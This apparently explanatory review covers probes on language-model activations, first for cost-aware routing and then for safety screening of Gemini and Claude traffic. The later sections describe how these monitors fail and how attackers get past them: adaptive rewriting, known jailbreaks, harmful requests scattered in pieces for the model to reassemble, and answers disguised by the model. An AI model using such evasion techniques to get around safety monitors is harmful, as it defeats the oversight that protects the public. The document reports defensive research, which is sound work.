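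Listed prices are an even worse guide to total cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher because it wrote about six times as many reasoning tokens.

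### Two predictions from one reading of the prompt

A model's activations contain information about how much it will write. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a linear probe on a reasoning model's activations for MATH problems, and its predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual number of reasoning tokens. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary questions, a probe at the end of the prompt had an average error of 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement.

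Those probes predict the length of an answer from the same model whose activations they use. Milios and Pal instead use one small model, which they call a scout, to predict the lengths of several other models' answers. The scout is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and like the encoder of Varshney and colleagues, it only reads the prompt. They take its activations at eight layers, both at the last token and averaged over the whole prompt, and fit two linear probes for each of the other models. One predicts the probability that the model's answer will be right, calibrated with Platt scaling, and the other predicts the logarithm of the answer's length.

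Converting a predicted logarithm back into tokens gives too low a figure. If an answer is equally likely to have 100 or 10,000 tokens, the average logarithm corresponds to 1,000 tokens, but the average length is 5,050. Milios and Pal correct for this by scaling the predictions up, using the probe's errors on the training problems. They then multiply the predicted length by the candidate's price per token and add the cost of reading the prompt. The router picks the candidate with the highest

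V·p − c

This is the p − λc rule with λ = 1/V, where V is the value of a right answer in dollars, except that the cost c now varies from problem to problem.

Suppose a right answer is worth a tenth of a cent, or $1 per 1,000 queries. At the average prices that Milios and Pal paid, a million output tokens cost $0.134 from gpt-oss-20b and $0.084 from deepseek-v4-flash, a stronger model that usually writes much more. On some problem, gpt-oss-20b at low effort has a 50% chance of success and deepseek-v4-flash has a 90% chance. If their median answers are 700 and 7,000 tokens long, the values per 1,000 such queries, leaving out the prompt, are:

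gpt-oss-20b: $0.50 − $0.09 = $0.41

deepseek-v4-flash: $0.90 − $0.59 = $0.31

A router that uses median lengths picks gpt-oss-20b. Now suppose the length probes predict that this problem needs only 400 tokens from gpt-oss-20b and 2,000 from deepseek-v4-flash:

gpt-oss-20b: $0.50 − $0.05 = $0.45

deepseek-v4-flash: $0.90 − $0.17 = $0.73

The router now picks deepseek-v4-flash, but it can reject that model on a long problem. At 20,000 tokens, the model would cost $1.68 per 1,000 queries, which is more than the right answers are worth.

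In the experiments, compared with median pricing, the length probes moved 19% to 38% of problems, those with short predicted answers, to deepseek-v4-flash. They moved another 9% to 18%, those with long predicted answers, to gpt-oss-20b at low effort.

### What it is worth to know the cost

The five candidates were gpt-oss-20b at low and medium effort, gpt-oss-120b at medium and high effort, and deepseek-v4-flash. Milios and Pal used nine datasets, with 275 to 550 training problems from each. They kept the same test problems but reshuffled the training and calibration problems ten times, refitted everything each time, and averaged the results.

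Varying V gives each router a curve of cost against accuracy. Milios and Pal compare two routers at 12 accuracy levels that both can reach, so a router can't look cheaper just because it is less accurate. The routers below use the same success predictions and differ only in how they estimate cost. The first two columns of results give the saving over median pricing. "Perfect knowledge" means knowing the actual length of every answer in advance. In the last column, the alternative is a router that estimates length from the success predictions alone.

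| Dataset | Perfect knowledge of cost | Length probe (95% interval) | Length probe against length from predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 40.1% | 27.8% (13.9 to 35.6) | 3.2% |
| APPS (code) | 34.4% | 16.8% (4.2 to 30.4) | −2.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | 35.8% | 9.4% (0.4 to 19.8) | −0.8% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 10.0% | 0.4% (−9.5 to 9.1) | 2.4% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 51.9% | 31.5% (23.9 to 37.7) | −3.0% |
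| AIME 1983–2024 (mathematics) | 29.2% | 14.9% (10.8 to 20.1) | 4.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 58.0% | 23.4% (17.1 to 29.0) | 18.4% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 60.6% | 33.0% (14.6 to 45.7) | 15.3% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning tasks) | 38.1% | 23.5% (9.4 to 35.2) | 22.6% |

On the eight datasets other than BigCodeBench, the probe saves 9% to 33%, while perfect knowledge would save 29% to 61%. Savings are similar when the baseline uses mean lengths instead of medians. Milios and Pal also compared the probe with estimators from earlier work, most of which they reimplemented. Across both median and mean pricing, the probe was cheaper in 69 of 72 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 50 of them.

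No predictor could save as much as perfect knowledge of answer lengths, because a model's answers to the same problem vary in length by chance. Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of one query differed by up to 9.7 times in reasoning tokens, but that is an extreme case. Milios and Pal found that differences between problems accounted for 71% to 99% of the variance in log length, and chance for the rest. They also estimated each answer's length from other answers to the same problem, which removes the advantage of knowing the chance variation in advance. This reduced the possible saving only from 45.9% to 41.2% on LiveCodeBench, but from 30.1% to 20.1% on AIME, where they had fewer answers to average.

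An operator has to choose V before seeing the test results, which was also a difficulty in choosing λ for the mathematics router. To test this, Milios and Pal chose V on the calibration problems for a range of accuracy targets. On six datasets, the length probe saved 20% to 38% compared with median pricing, whose V was chosen the same way. However, accuracy missed the target by 2 to 5 points on average, so an operator who needs a guaranteed accuracy would have to leave a margin.

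Most of the saving depends on having a cheap candidate that solves a good share of the problems. Without gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the saving fell from 27.8% to 6.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 31.5% to 16.2% on Omni-MATH. The probe is much less useful for choosing between two strong models. When Milios and Pal priced gpt-oss-120b at high effort the same per token as deepseek-v4-flash, choosing between the two with perfect knowledge of cost would have saved 11% to 36%, but the router saved at most 7% over calling deepseek-v4-flash alone.

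### Where the probe saves little

The probe does poorly on two coding sets, BigCodeBench and CodeContests, for different reasons. BigCodeBench asks for functions that use common programming libraries, and the solutions are short and similar. Each candidate's long answers are only two to four times the length of its short ones, so even perfect predictions would save little.

A router could save a lot on CodeContests, but neither the probe nor any other estimator captured more than about a quarter of the possible saving. The probe doesn't predict length well enough. It explains only 35% to 52% of the variation in log length, although at least 92% of that variation is between problems. It seems to lack information about how hard each problem is. Milios and Pal measured difficulty by how often the other candidate models solved a problem, and adding this measure improved the probe's prediction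 much more on CodeContests than on LiveCodeBench. A real router can't use this measure because it requires running the models first.

Neither failure was predictable from simple statistics. Milios and Pal tried to forecast the possible saving from how much lengths and prices vary, but the forecasts failed on held-out datasets. An operator therefore has to run every candidate on a sample of real queries to find out whether predicting cost is worthwhile.

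The benefit is also much smaller for models that don't reason at length. Milios and Pal repeated the test with five such candidates, including Llama 3.1 8B and deepseek-v4-flash with its reasoning turned off. The probe's saving fell from 27.8% to 12.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 31.5% to 6.8% on Omni-MATH, and from 25.8% to 0.8% on a part of MMLU-Pro. There was less to save, and much of the variation in length came from malfunctions. On 9% to 12% of the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B kept writing until it hit the 16,000-token limit, usually because it was repeating itself, and this was hard to predict from the prompt.

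This may explain an earlier negative result. *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that predicts each query's cost from its text. According to Milios and Pal, its tests showed little advantage over using each model's average cost, but they included almost no reasoning models.

### When predicted success already gives the length

If harder problems also get longer answers, a router can estimate length from the success probes instead of a separate length probe. Milios and Pal tested this by predicting each candidate's answer length from the success scores of all five candidates. On the coding and mathematics sets, routing with these predictions cost within about 4% of routing with the length probe, and slightly less on some sets. A problem's measured difficulty explained about half the variation in log length on LiveCodeBench, AIME and CodeContests, and about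 a third on Omni-MATH and APPS.

On MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, difficulty explained less than a fifth of the variation in answer length. A history question that is hard because the fact is obscure can need only a short answer, while an easy calculation can take many lines. The length probe was 18.4% cheaper than the success-based estimate on MMLU-Pro and 22.6% cheaper on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It was 15.3% cheaper on SuperGPQA, but that saving varied more between training sets.

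The success probes also seem to detect more than difficulty. In one LiveCodeBench run, estimating length from the success scores saved 34.4% over median pricing, compared with 21.5% when estimating it from measured difficulty. Even among problems that all the other candidates always solved, those with lower success scores tended to have longer answers.

The scout's activations aren't needed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The benchmark has 23 tasks, each with its own instructions and answer format, so a prompt's wording identifies its task, and the task predicts much of the answer's length. With the full training set, four text-based estimators saved about as much as the probe.

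### Few labels, new benchmarks and mixed traffic

The length probe can learn from few examples. With 20 training problems, it saved 22.3% on LiveCodeBench, 22.5% on Omni-MATH, 19.5% on SuperGPQA, 14.2% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and 11.9% on MMLU-Pro. This is 51% to 81% of what it saved with the full training sets, and no estimator from earlier work saved more than 10.3%. However, the success probes were still trained on several hundred graded problems. The main advantage of length labels is that they need no grading, so an operator who records token counts already has them.

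Milios and Pal also tested the whole router on new benchmarks. They trained both probes on other coding sets, or on other mathematics and knowledge sets, and used no labels from the new benchmark. The table shows the saving compared with a router that was trained on the new benchmark and used that benchmark's median lengths.

| New benchmark | Both probes trained on the new benchmark | Both probes trained elsewhere | Success probe trained elsewhere, with median pricing |
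|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 27.8% | 26.0% | −9.4% |
| APPS | 16.8% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| AIME | 14.9% | 14.3% | −1.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 33.0% | 22.5% | −11.2% |
| Omni-MATH (smaller set) | 17.8% | 4.0% | −23.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23.5% | −3.4% | −21.0% |

The router kept nearly all of its savings on the first four benchmarks, lost a third of them on SuperGPQA, and saved little or nothing on the last two, so it would be sensible to collect a few labels from the new traffic. Most of the successful transfer came from the length probes. The success probes transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.83 on LiveCodeBench.

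Estimating length from predicted success also transferred badly, because equally hard problems can have answers of very different lengths. When a candidate model solved problems from two benchmarks at the same rate, the lengths of its answers still differed by a factor of about three on average. The length probe predicted most of these differences, even for benchmarks it had not been trained on.

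A router for mixed traffic might get most of its saving just by recognising the type of question. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that picking the best model for each task type closed 61.3% of the accuracy gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for every question. That figure is probably too high, because the rule was fitted and tested on the same small set of 294 questions.

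Milios and Pal tested whether this also applies to cost by mixing all nine benchmarks, with 150 test problems from each. Using a separate median length for each benchmark cut cost by 12.2% compared with using one median per candidate. The length probe cut cost by 31.8% from the same baseline without being told which benchmark a problem came from. Its cost was 22.4% lower than with separate medians (95% interval 16.5 to 27.6), so the probe distinguishes problems with long answers from those with short ones within a benchmark. This is stronger evidence for reading activations than the single-benchmark results, because real traffic is mixed and a deployed router would also have to guess the category.

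### How small the scout can be

Milios and Pal tested scouts from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest scout saved 24.1%, the 1.7-billion scout 27.6% and the 14-billion scout 28.8%. On Omni-MATH, the 14-billion scout saved no more than the smallest, and on MMLU-Pro the saving levelled off at about 20% from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. Savings therefore grow little beyond about 2 billion parameters. Reading a prompt costs about seven times as much with the 14-billion scout as with the smallest, and above 4 billion parameters the extra cost outweighs any gain.

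Small models from three other families also worked, with savings of 25% to 28% on Omni-MATH. Milios and Pal also tried predicting length from a text-embedding model's summary of the prompt. The router based on the scout was 10% to 23% cheaper than this one on LiveCodeBench, Omni-MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME. The two models are the same size, so the advantage comes from what the scout's activations represent.

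### Compared with always calling one good model

These savings are all measured against another router, but an operator could instead send every query to deepseek-v4-flash. It was the most accurate candidate on five of the nine datasets and within 1.6 points of gpt-oss-120b at high effort on the others, at 17% to 37% of that candidate's cost.

The router is of little use to an operator who wants the highest accuracy. Its most accurate setting scored 2 points above the best candidate on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, tied with it on AIME and fell 0.2 to 2.7 points short on the other seven datasets. Where the router matched deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy, it cost at least as much as calling that model every time. Better length predictions can't change this, because the most accurate setting doesn't take cost into account.

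The router saves money if the operator accepts more errors. Giving up five points of accuracy cut costs by 15% to 40% compared with deepseek-v4-flash on six datasets. On LiveCodeBench, the router reached 90% of that model's accuracy at 49% of its cost, whereas median pricing needed 69%. Calling deepseek-v4-flash costs $0.90 per 1,000 LiveCodeBench queries. The router saves about 46 cents of that but gets about 90 more answers wrong, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about half a cent.

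An operator can also trade accuracy for cost without a router, by sending a fixed share of queries at random to a cheaper model. On six datasets, the router cost 15% to 47% less than the best random mix with the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro and AIME, the same success probes with median pricing did not beat the random mix, so routing was worth doing there only with the length probe. On APPS, BigCodeBench and CodeContests, the router only tied with the random mix, so the 16.8% saving on APPS improved a router that was probably not worth using.

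The router is more useful when the cost of each call is strictly limited. Milios and Pal set the limit at deepseek-v4-flash's median cost per call and counted any call that exceeded it as a failure. Under this limit, the router scored 8.2 points higher than deepseek-v4-flash alone on LiveCodeBench and 7.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro. With looser limits, it tied or fell up to 3 points behind. *R2-Router* (2026) controls length instead of predicting it. It chooses both a model and a length budget, then instructs the model to stay within that budget. The paper reports costs between a fifth and a quarter of those of existing routers.

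The comparison also depends on which models are available and what they cost. Milios and Pal tested a pool without deepseek-v4-flash or gpt-oss-120b. Its most accurate model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, cost about ten times as much as gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. The length probe still saved 29.5% compared with median pricing on LiveCodeBench and 22.7% on MMLU-Pro, but the 12.4% saving on Omni-MATH was within the noise. The router's most accurate setting was again 1.6 to 3.2 points less accurate than the best single model.

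## Google's screening of Gemini prompts for cyber misuse

A safety gate uses a probe to judge whether a request is harmful, not how likely the model is to answer it well. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their January 2026 paper covers screening prompts but not answers. They report that the findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

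The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read every prompt, which could double serving costs if that model is about as capable as Gemini. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

### Why cyber misuse is hard to separate from ordinary work

Attackers and defenders often want the same information. The researchers' harmless prompts include a question about how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and requests to review code for vulnerabilities. A tester with permission to break into a system and a criminal without it could send the same prompt, and a classifier that reads only the prompt could not tell them apart. Google has faced the same problem with its products. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company restricted a model that finds and patches software flaws to governments and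 trusted partners, citing the technology's "dual-use nature".

Ordinary programming requests also look somewhat like attacks, and they are far more common. If one in 10,000 coding prompts were an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks. A probe that catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight false alarms on everyday traffic heavily when they set the threshold.

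### Why the probe reads every token

A harmful request can appear anywhere in a prompt, for example in one sentence before the code for several software projects. The activation at the last token may not clearly represent that sentence, and, as Zhao and colleagues found, it may reflect the model's upcoming refusal more than the harm. The Gemini probes therefore take the activation of every token, at a layer halfway through the model, and pool them into one score.

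The simplest method is mean pooling. With xⱼ as the activation of token j, w as the weights and n as the number of tokens, the score is

mean = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Attention pooling first passes each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector yⱼ. It then learns two sets of weights. One, v, gives each token a score, and the other, q, determines how much that score counts:

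attention = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduce, drops the weighting and keeps only the highest token score:

MultiMax = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

The attention and MultiMax formulas describe a single head. The actual probes have several heads, each with its own weights, and add up their results.

The table shows how the pooled score changes as a prompt gets longer. The prompt again contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that score +5 each, and its other tokens score −1 each. For attention pooling, q·y in this example is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one.

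| Prompt length | Mean | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.00 | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.94 | 3.82 | 5.00 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.97 | 5.00 |

In a 1,000-token prompt, attention pooling still detects a harmful passage that averaging misses. In a 900,000-token prompt, there are so many harmless tokens that they outweigh the passage even if attention pooling gives each harmful token 400 times as much weight as a harmless one.

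Adding tokens to a prompt does not lower the maximum, but it raises the risk that a harmless one triggers a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, MultiMax would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe applies attention pooling within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window score. Tokens outside a window don't affect its score, so the harmful passage still scores +5. A window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 scores only −0.4 if all ten count equally. However, attention may give the stray token most of the weight, so the probe only partly protects against such tokens.

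### Training on one kind of traffic and testing on another

The training set is small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 conversations that build up to an attack over several turns. The harmless data includes random coding and chat prompts from Google users, with personal information removed, and material from Gemini's training.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the data they used to train the probes and set their thresholds. They took user traffic for training from one Google product, and traffic for setting thresholds and testing from another. They set the thresholds on everyday prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probes only on everyday coding prompts. This makes the test harder and keeps them from tuning the threshold to the test traffic.

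The training data also contained no long prompts. To make long test prompts, the researchers surrounded a short attack or a harmless coding request with code from public software projects. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request also appeared in the training data. They also applied existing jailbreaks to the short test attacks, and the training data did not include these jailbreaks either.

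Only part of this test is real traffic. Experts collected the short attacks, while the multi-turn conversations and long prompts are artificial. The long prompts also suit a ten-token window because each contains a short, explicit request. A long document that is harmful only when its many innocent-looking parts are combined could be much harder to catch.

### Error rates by type of prompt

The table gives the share of harmless prompts each classifier flagged and the share of attacks it missed. "Window" is the preferred probe. "Gemini 2.5 Flash" is the language model itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

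| Test prompts | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Everyday coding, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Everyday coding, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
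| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The results on long prompts largely match the toy example. Mean and attention pooling missed nearly all the attacks. Attention pooling raised no false alarms on long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues say at one point that it raised too many. MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3% of harmless short ones. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low.

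Training on long prompts would also have solved the problem. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The window avoids this extra cost. On 12 ordinary classification datasets, where training and test data matched, plain attention pooling was among the best designs.

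Multi-turn attacks remain hard to detect. The window probe missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as Flash, possibly in part because it was trained on only 41 examples. A linear probe that takes the maximum of a moving average missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations, apparently because it detected the topic rather than the intent.

The window probe raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions. The evidence on conversations is limited, however, because the published rates are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless ones. If so, the 11.5% rate represents seven conversations and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%.

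The window probe missed a smaller share of attacks with a jailbreak (2.4%) than without one (8.6%). Perhaps the probe detects the jailbreak text itself, which would help against known jailbreaks but not necessarily against new ones.

### Whether the probe matches a language model

Kramár and colleagues combine all these errors into one weighted figure. The window probe scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. A variant of the window probe scored 2.50%, so by this measure it beat only Flash Lite, although they describe it as better than all the language models.

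However, the ranking depends on how heavily the measure weights missed attacks, so whether the probe or the language model is the better classifier can depend on how bad a provider considers a missed attack. An earlier version of the measure gave missed attacks a fifth of their current weight, and the researchers changed it because its thresholds let too many attacks through. Under the earlier weights, the window probe scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The probe's threshold was higher under those weights, so it flagged only 0.2% of everyday coding prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks.

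The researchers also searched for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that also relies on taking maximums and scored 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the window probe's score. The researchers describe this probe as trained only on short prompts, which is true of its weights, but the search used some long prompts to choose the design. Its good results on long prompts are therefore less surprising.

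### Two thresholds and a language model

In the cascade, the probe accepts prompts that score at or below a threshold τ₁, flags those at or above a higher threshold τ₂, and sends the rest to a language model. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then work inwards from both ends of the score range, assigning prompts to the probe where this adds the least error per language model call avoided.

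In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, a false alarm on an everyday prompt has a penalty of 50 and a missed attack has a penalty of 5. If the probe accepts the 900 lowest-scoring prompts, it avoids one false alarm that Flash would have raised but misses two attacks that Flash would have caught, so the total penalty falls by 40. If it also flags the 20 highest-scoring prompts, it catches two attacks that Flash would have missed, which lowers the penalty by another 10. If the probe accepted 40 more prompts, it would miss three more attacks and add 15 to the penalty, so the remaining 80 prompts, or 8%, go to Flash. The cascade has a lower total penalty than Flash alone because the two classifiers make different mistakes.

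In the experiments, the best cascade with Flash sent about 8% of cases to the language model and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Cascades with Flash performed better than those with Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate favored Pro by leaving out its reasoning tokens. Anthropic screens Claude's traffic with a similar two-stage system.

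These figures seem inconsistent. If the 8% of prompts that reach Flash were of average length, checking them would cost about one twelfth as much as checking every prompt, not one fiftieth. They may be shorter than average, which is plausible because some test prompts run to 900,000 tokens. In an appendix, the researchers also report that about 3% of prompts reach Flash in the same cascade, which would be more consistent with the stated cost.

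A more important caveat is that the accuracy figures are uncertain. Most of the cascades have overlapping confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into their order. The intervals are also rough. Those for probes reflect how much the result varies when the researchers train 100 new copies and pick the best, but not the limited size of the test set. For cascades, the researchers approximate the error as a weighted average of the probe's and the language model's errors. That average can't be lower than both, so it can't capture the advantage they report, which is that a cascade has a lower error than either one alone. They also chose the best cascades using test results, which tends to make those cascades look better than they are, though they consider the effect harmless because they varied only one setting.

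The evidence for the large cost saving is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash, it would still be attractive because it costs a small fraction as much to run.

A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. Flash catches more multi-turn attacks than the probe does, but it never receives an attack that the probe scores below τ₁. Lowering τ₁ would send more of these attacks to Flash, along with many more harmless prompts.

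### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the defence. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote known attacks to disguise them, and the window probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The probe with plain attention pooling missed 43.4%, so the better pooling made almost no difference here. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%.

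Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, and the monitor would have been right to let those through. The researchers therefore compared Gemini's answer to each rewritten prompt with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. They counted an attack as successful only if the prompt got past the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the other version's.

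These attacks were fairly simple, and someone who studied the system for weeks might devise better ones. A probe like this is probably most useful against people who make little effort to hide what they want. For people who try harder to hide it, a provider also needs defences that don't depend on a single prompt, such as looking at a user's behaviour over time.

### What Google has disclosed since

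Google's later documents confirm that it still runs safeguards against cyber misuse but give little detail about how they work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) puts the model below the company's critical capability level for cyber risk and refers readers to an earlier model's card for the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) announces stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and training to reduce refusals of beneficial requests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* claims that the new safeguards make the model "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks".

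Screening is still needed. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, the model reaches the alert threshold for cyber risk, a warning level set below the critical one, and ships with updated safeguards. None of the three model cards mentions probes, so it's unclear whether the current models use the window probe, a later design or something else. Kramár and colleagues don't give error rates from the live system either, and the only public measurements of these probes are from the test sets.

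## Anthropic's two-stage screening of Claude traffic

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for requests that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which a linear probe on Claude's activations scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a separate language model. The probe keeps scoring while Claude writes its answer, so the screening is not limited to the prompt. Anthropic had earlier studied probes that read only the prompt, but moved to reading the whole exchange because some attacks are hard to recognise from the prompt alone.

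### A forerunner that read only the prompt

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, are separate language models trained on synthetic examples. Other models generate these examples from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. Using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

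In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that need less compute. They screened only prompts, partly because prompts make up most of the tokens that Claude processes. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on disguised versions of dangerous questions and on prompts that outside testers had used to get past Claude's own refusals.

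A probe with mean pooling did worse than the smallest language model they tried, because averaging again diluted short harmful passages. A better version gives each token a score, sₜ, and keeps a moving average:

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

The prompt's score is the highest value that this average reaches. A dangerous sentence raises the average more than one odd word does. For example, after two tokens that score 0.1, a single token at 0.9 raises it to 0.49, and three in a row raise it to 0.80.

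This probe's accuracy fell between those of two separate classifiers that needed about 2% and 9% as much computation as the model they guarded. Retraining only the model's final layer as a classifier was more accurate, performing about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25%. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-size classifier as the second, cut the computation needed for screening by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. The computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

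The study's main weakness is that nobody tried to get past the probes. The testers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these monitors. Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Attacks that are hard to see in the prompt

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers screened the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another, which did not see the prompt. Further testing revealed two ways to get past them. In the first, the attacker breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. In the second, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it.

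These attacks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The researchers were still concerned, because the large gap between the two suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer, alongside the prompt, as Claude writes it. The researchers found that a request scattered across the prompt often becomes recognisable only after the answer begins, when the model reassembles the pieces. A gate on the prompt has to decide before then. Claude's activations might already contain traces of the hidden request by the end of the prompt, but the researchers didn't test a prompt-only probe on these attacks.

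To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that work on many questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate per query. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

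This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt-only screening, because the old system already had a classifier for answers. The new one also used a larger model to read the answers, needed about 50% more compute and guarded a different version of Claude. The counts are small, too. If the systems were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of exposing a flaw, the exchange classifier would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time.

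### Replacing the first language model with a probe

Anthropic first tried to reduce the cost with a cascade of two language models. The first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second stage on all traffic, the first stage cost about 33% as much and the second added about 10%, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total cost. Escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, so the obvious next step was to make the first stage cheaper.

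A linear probe needs a tiny fraction of the computation that a separate classifier does. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

For each token, Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long vector and applies a single set of weights to it. It let through about 1.4% of a fixed collection of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

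Training the probe to judge an unfinished exchange was harder. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on that paragraph.

The researchers made two changes. The first was to smooth the probe's raw scores by averaging them over the last 16 tokens. (In use, they replace this with a moving average, which needs less memory.) The second was to make the tokens with the highest smoothed scores count most in the training penalty. With z̄ₜ as the smoothed score at token t, each token's penalty gets the weight

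weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

For example, suppose the smoothed scores at four points in an exchange are −4, −4, −4 and 3. The last point gets 99.7% of the weight. The penalty at each point is the same −log p or −log(1 − p) as for an ordinary probe, and the totals are:

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
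| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

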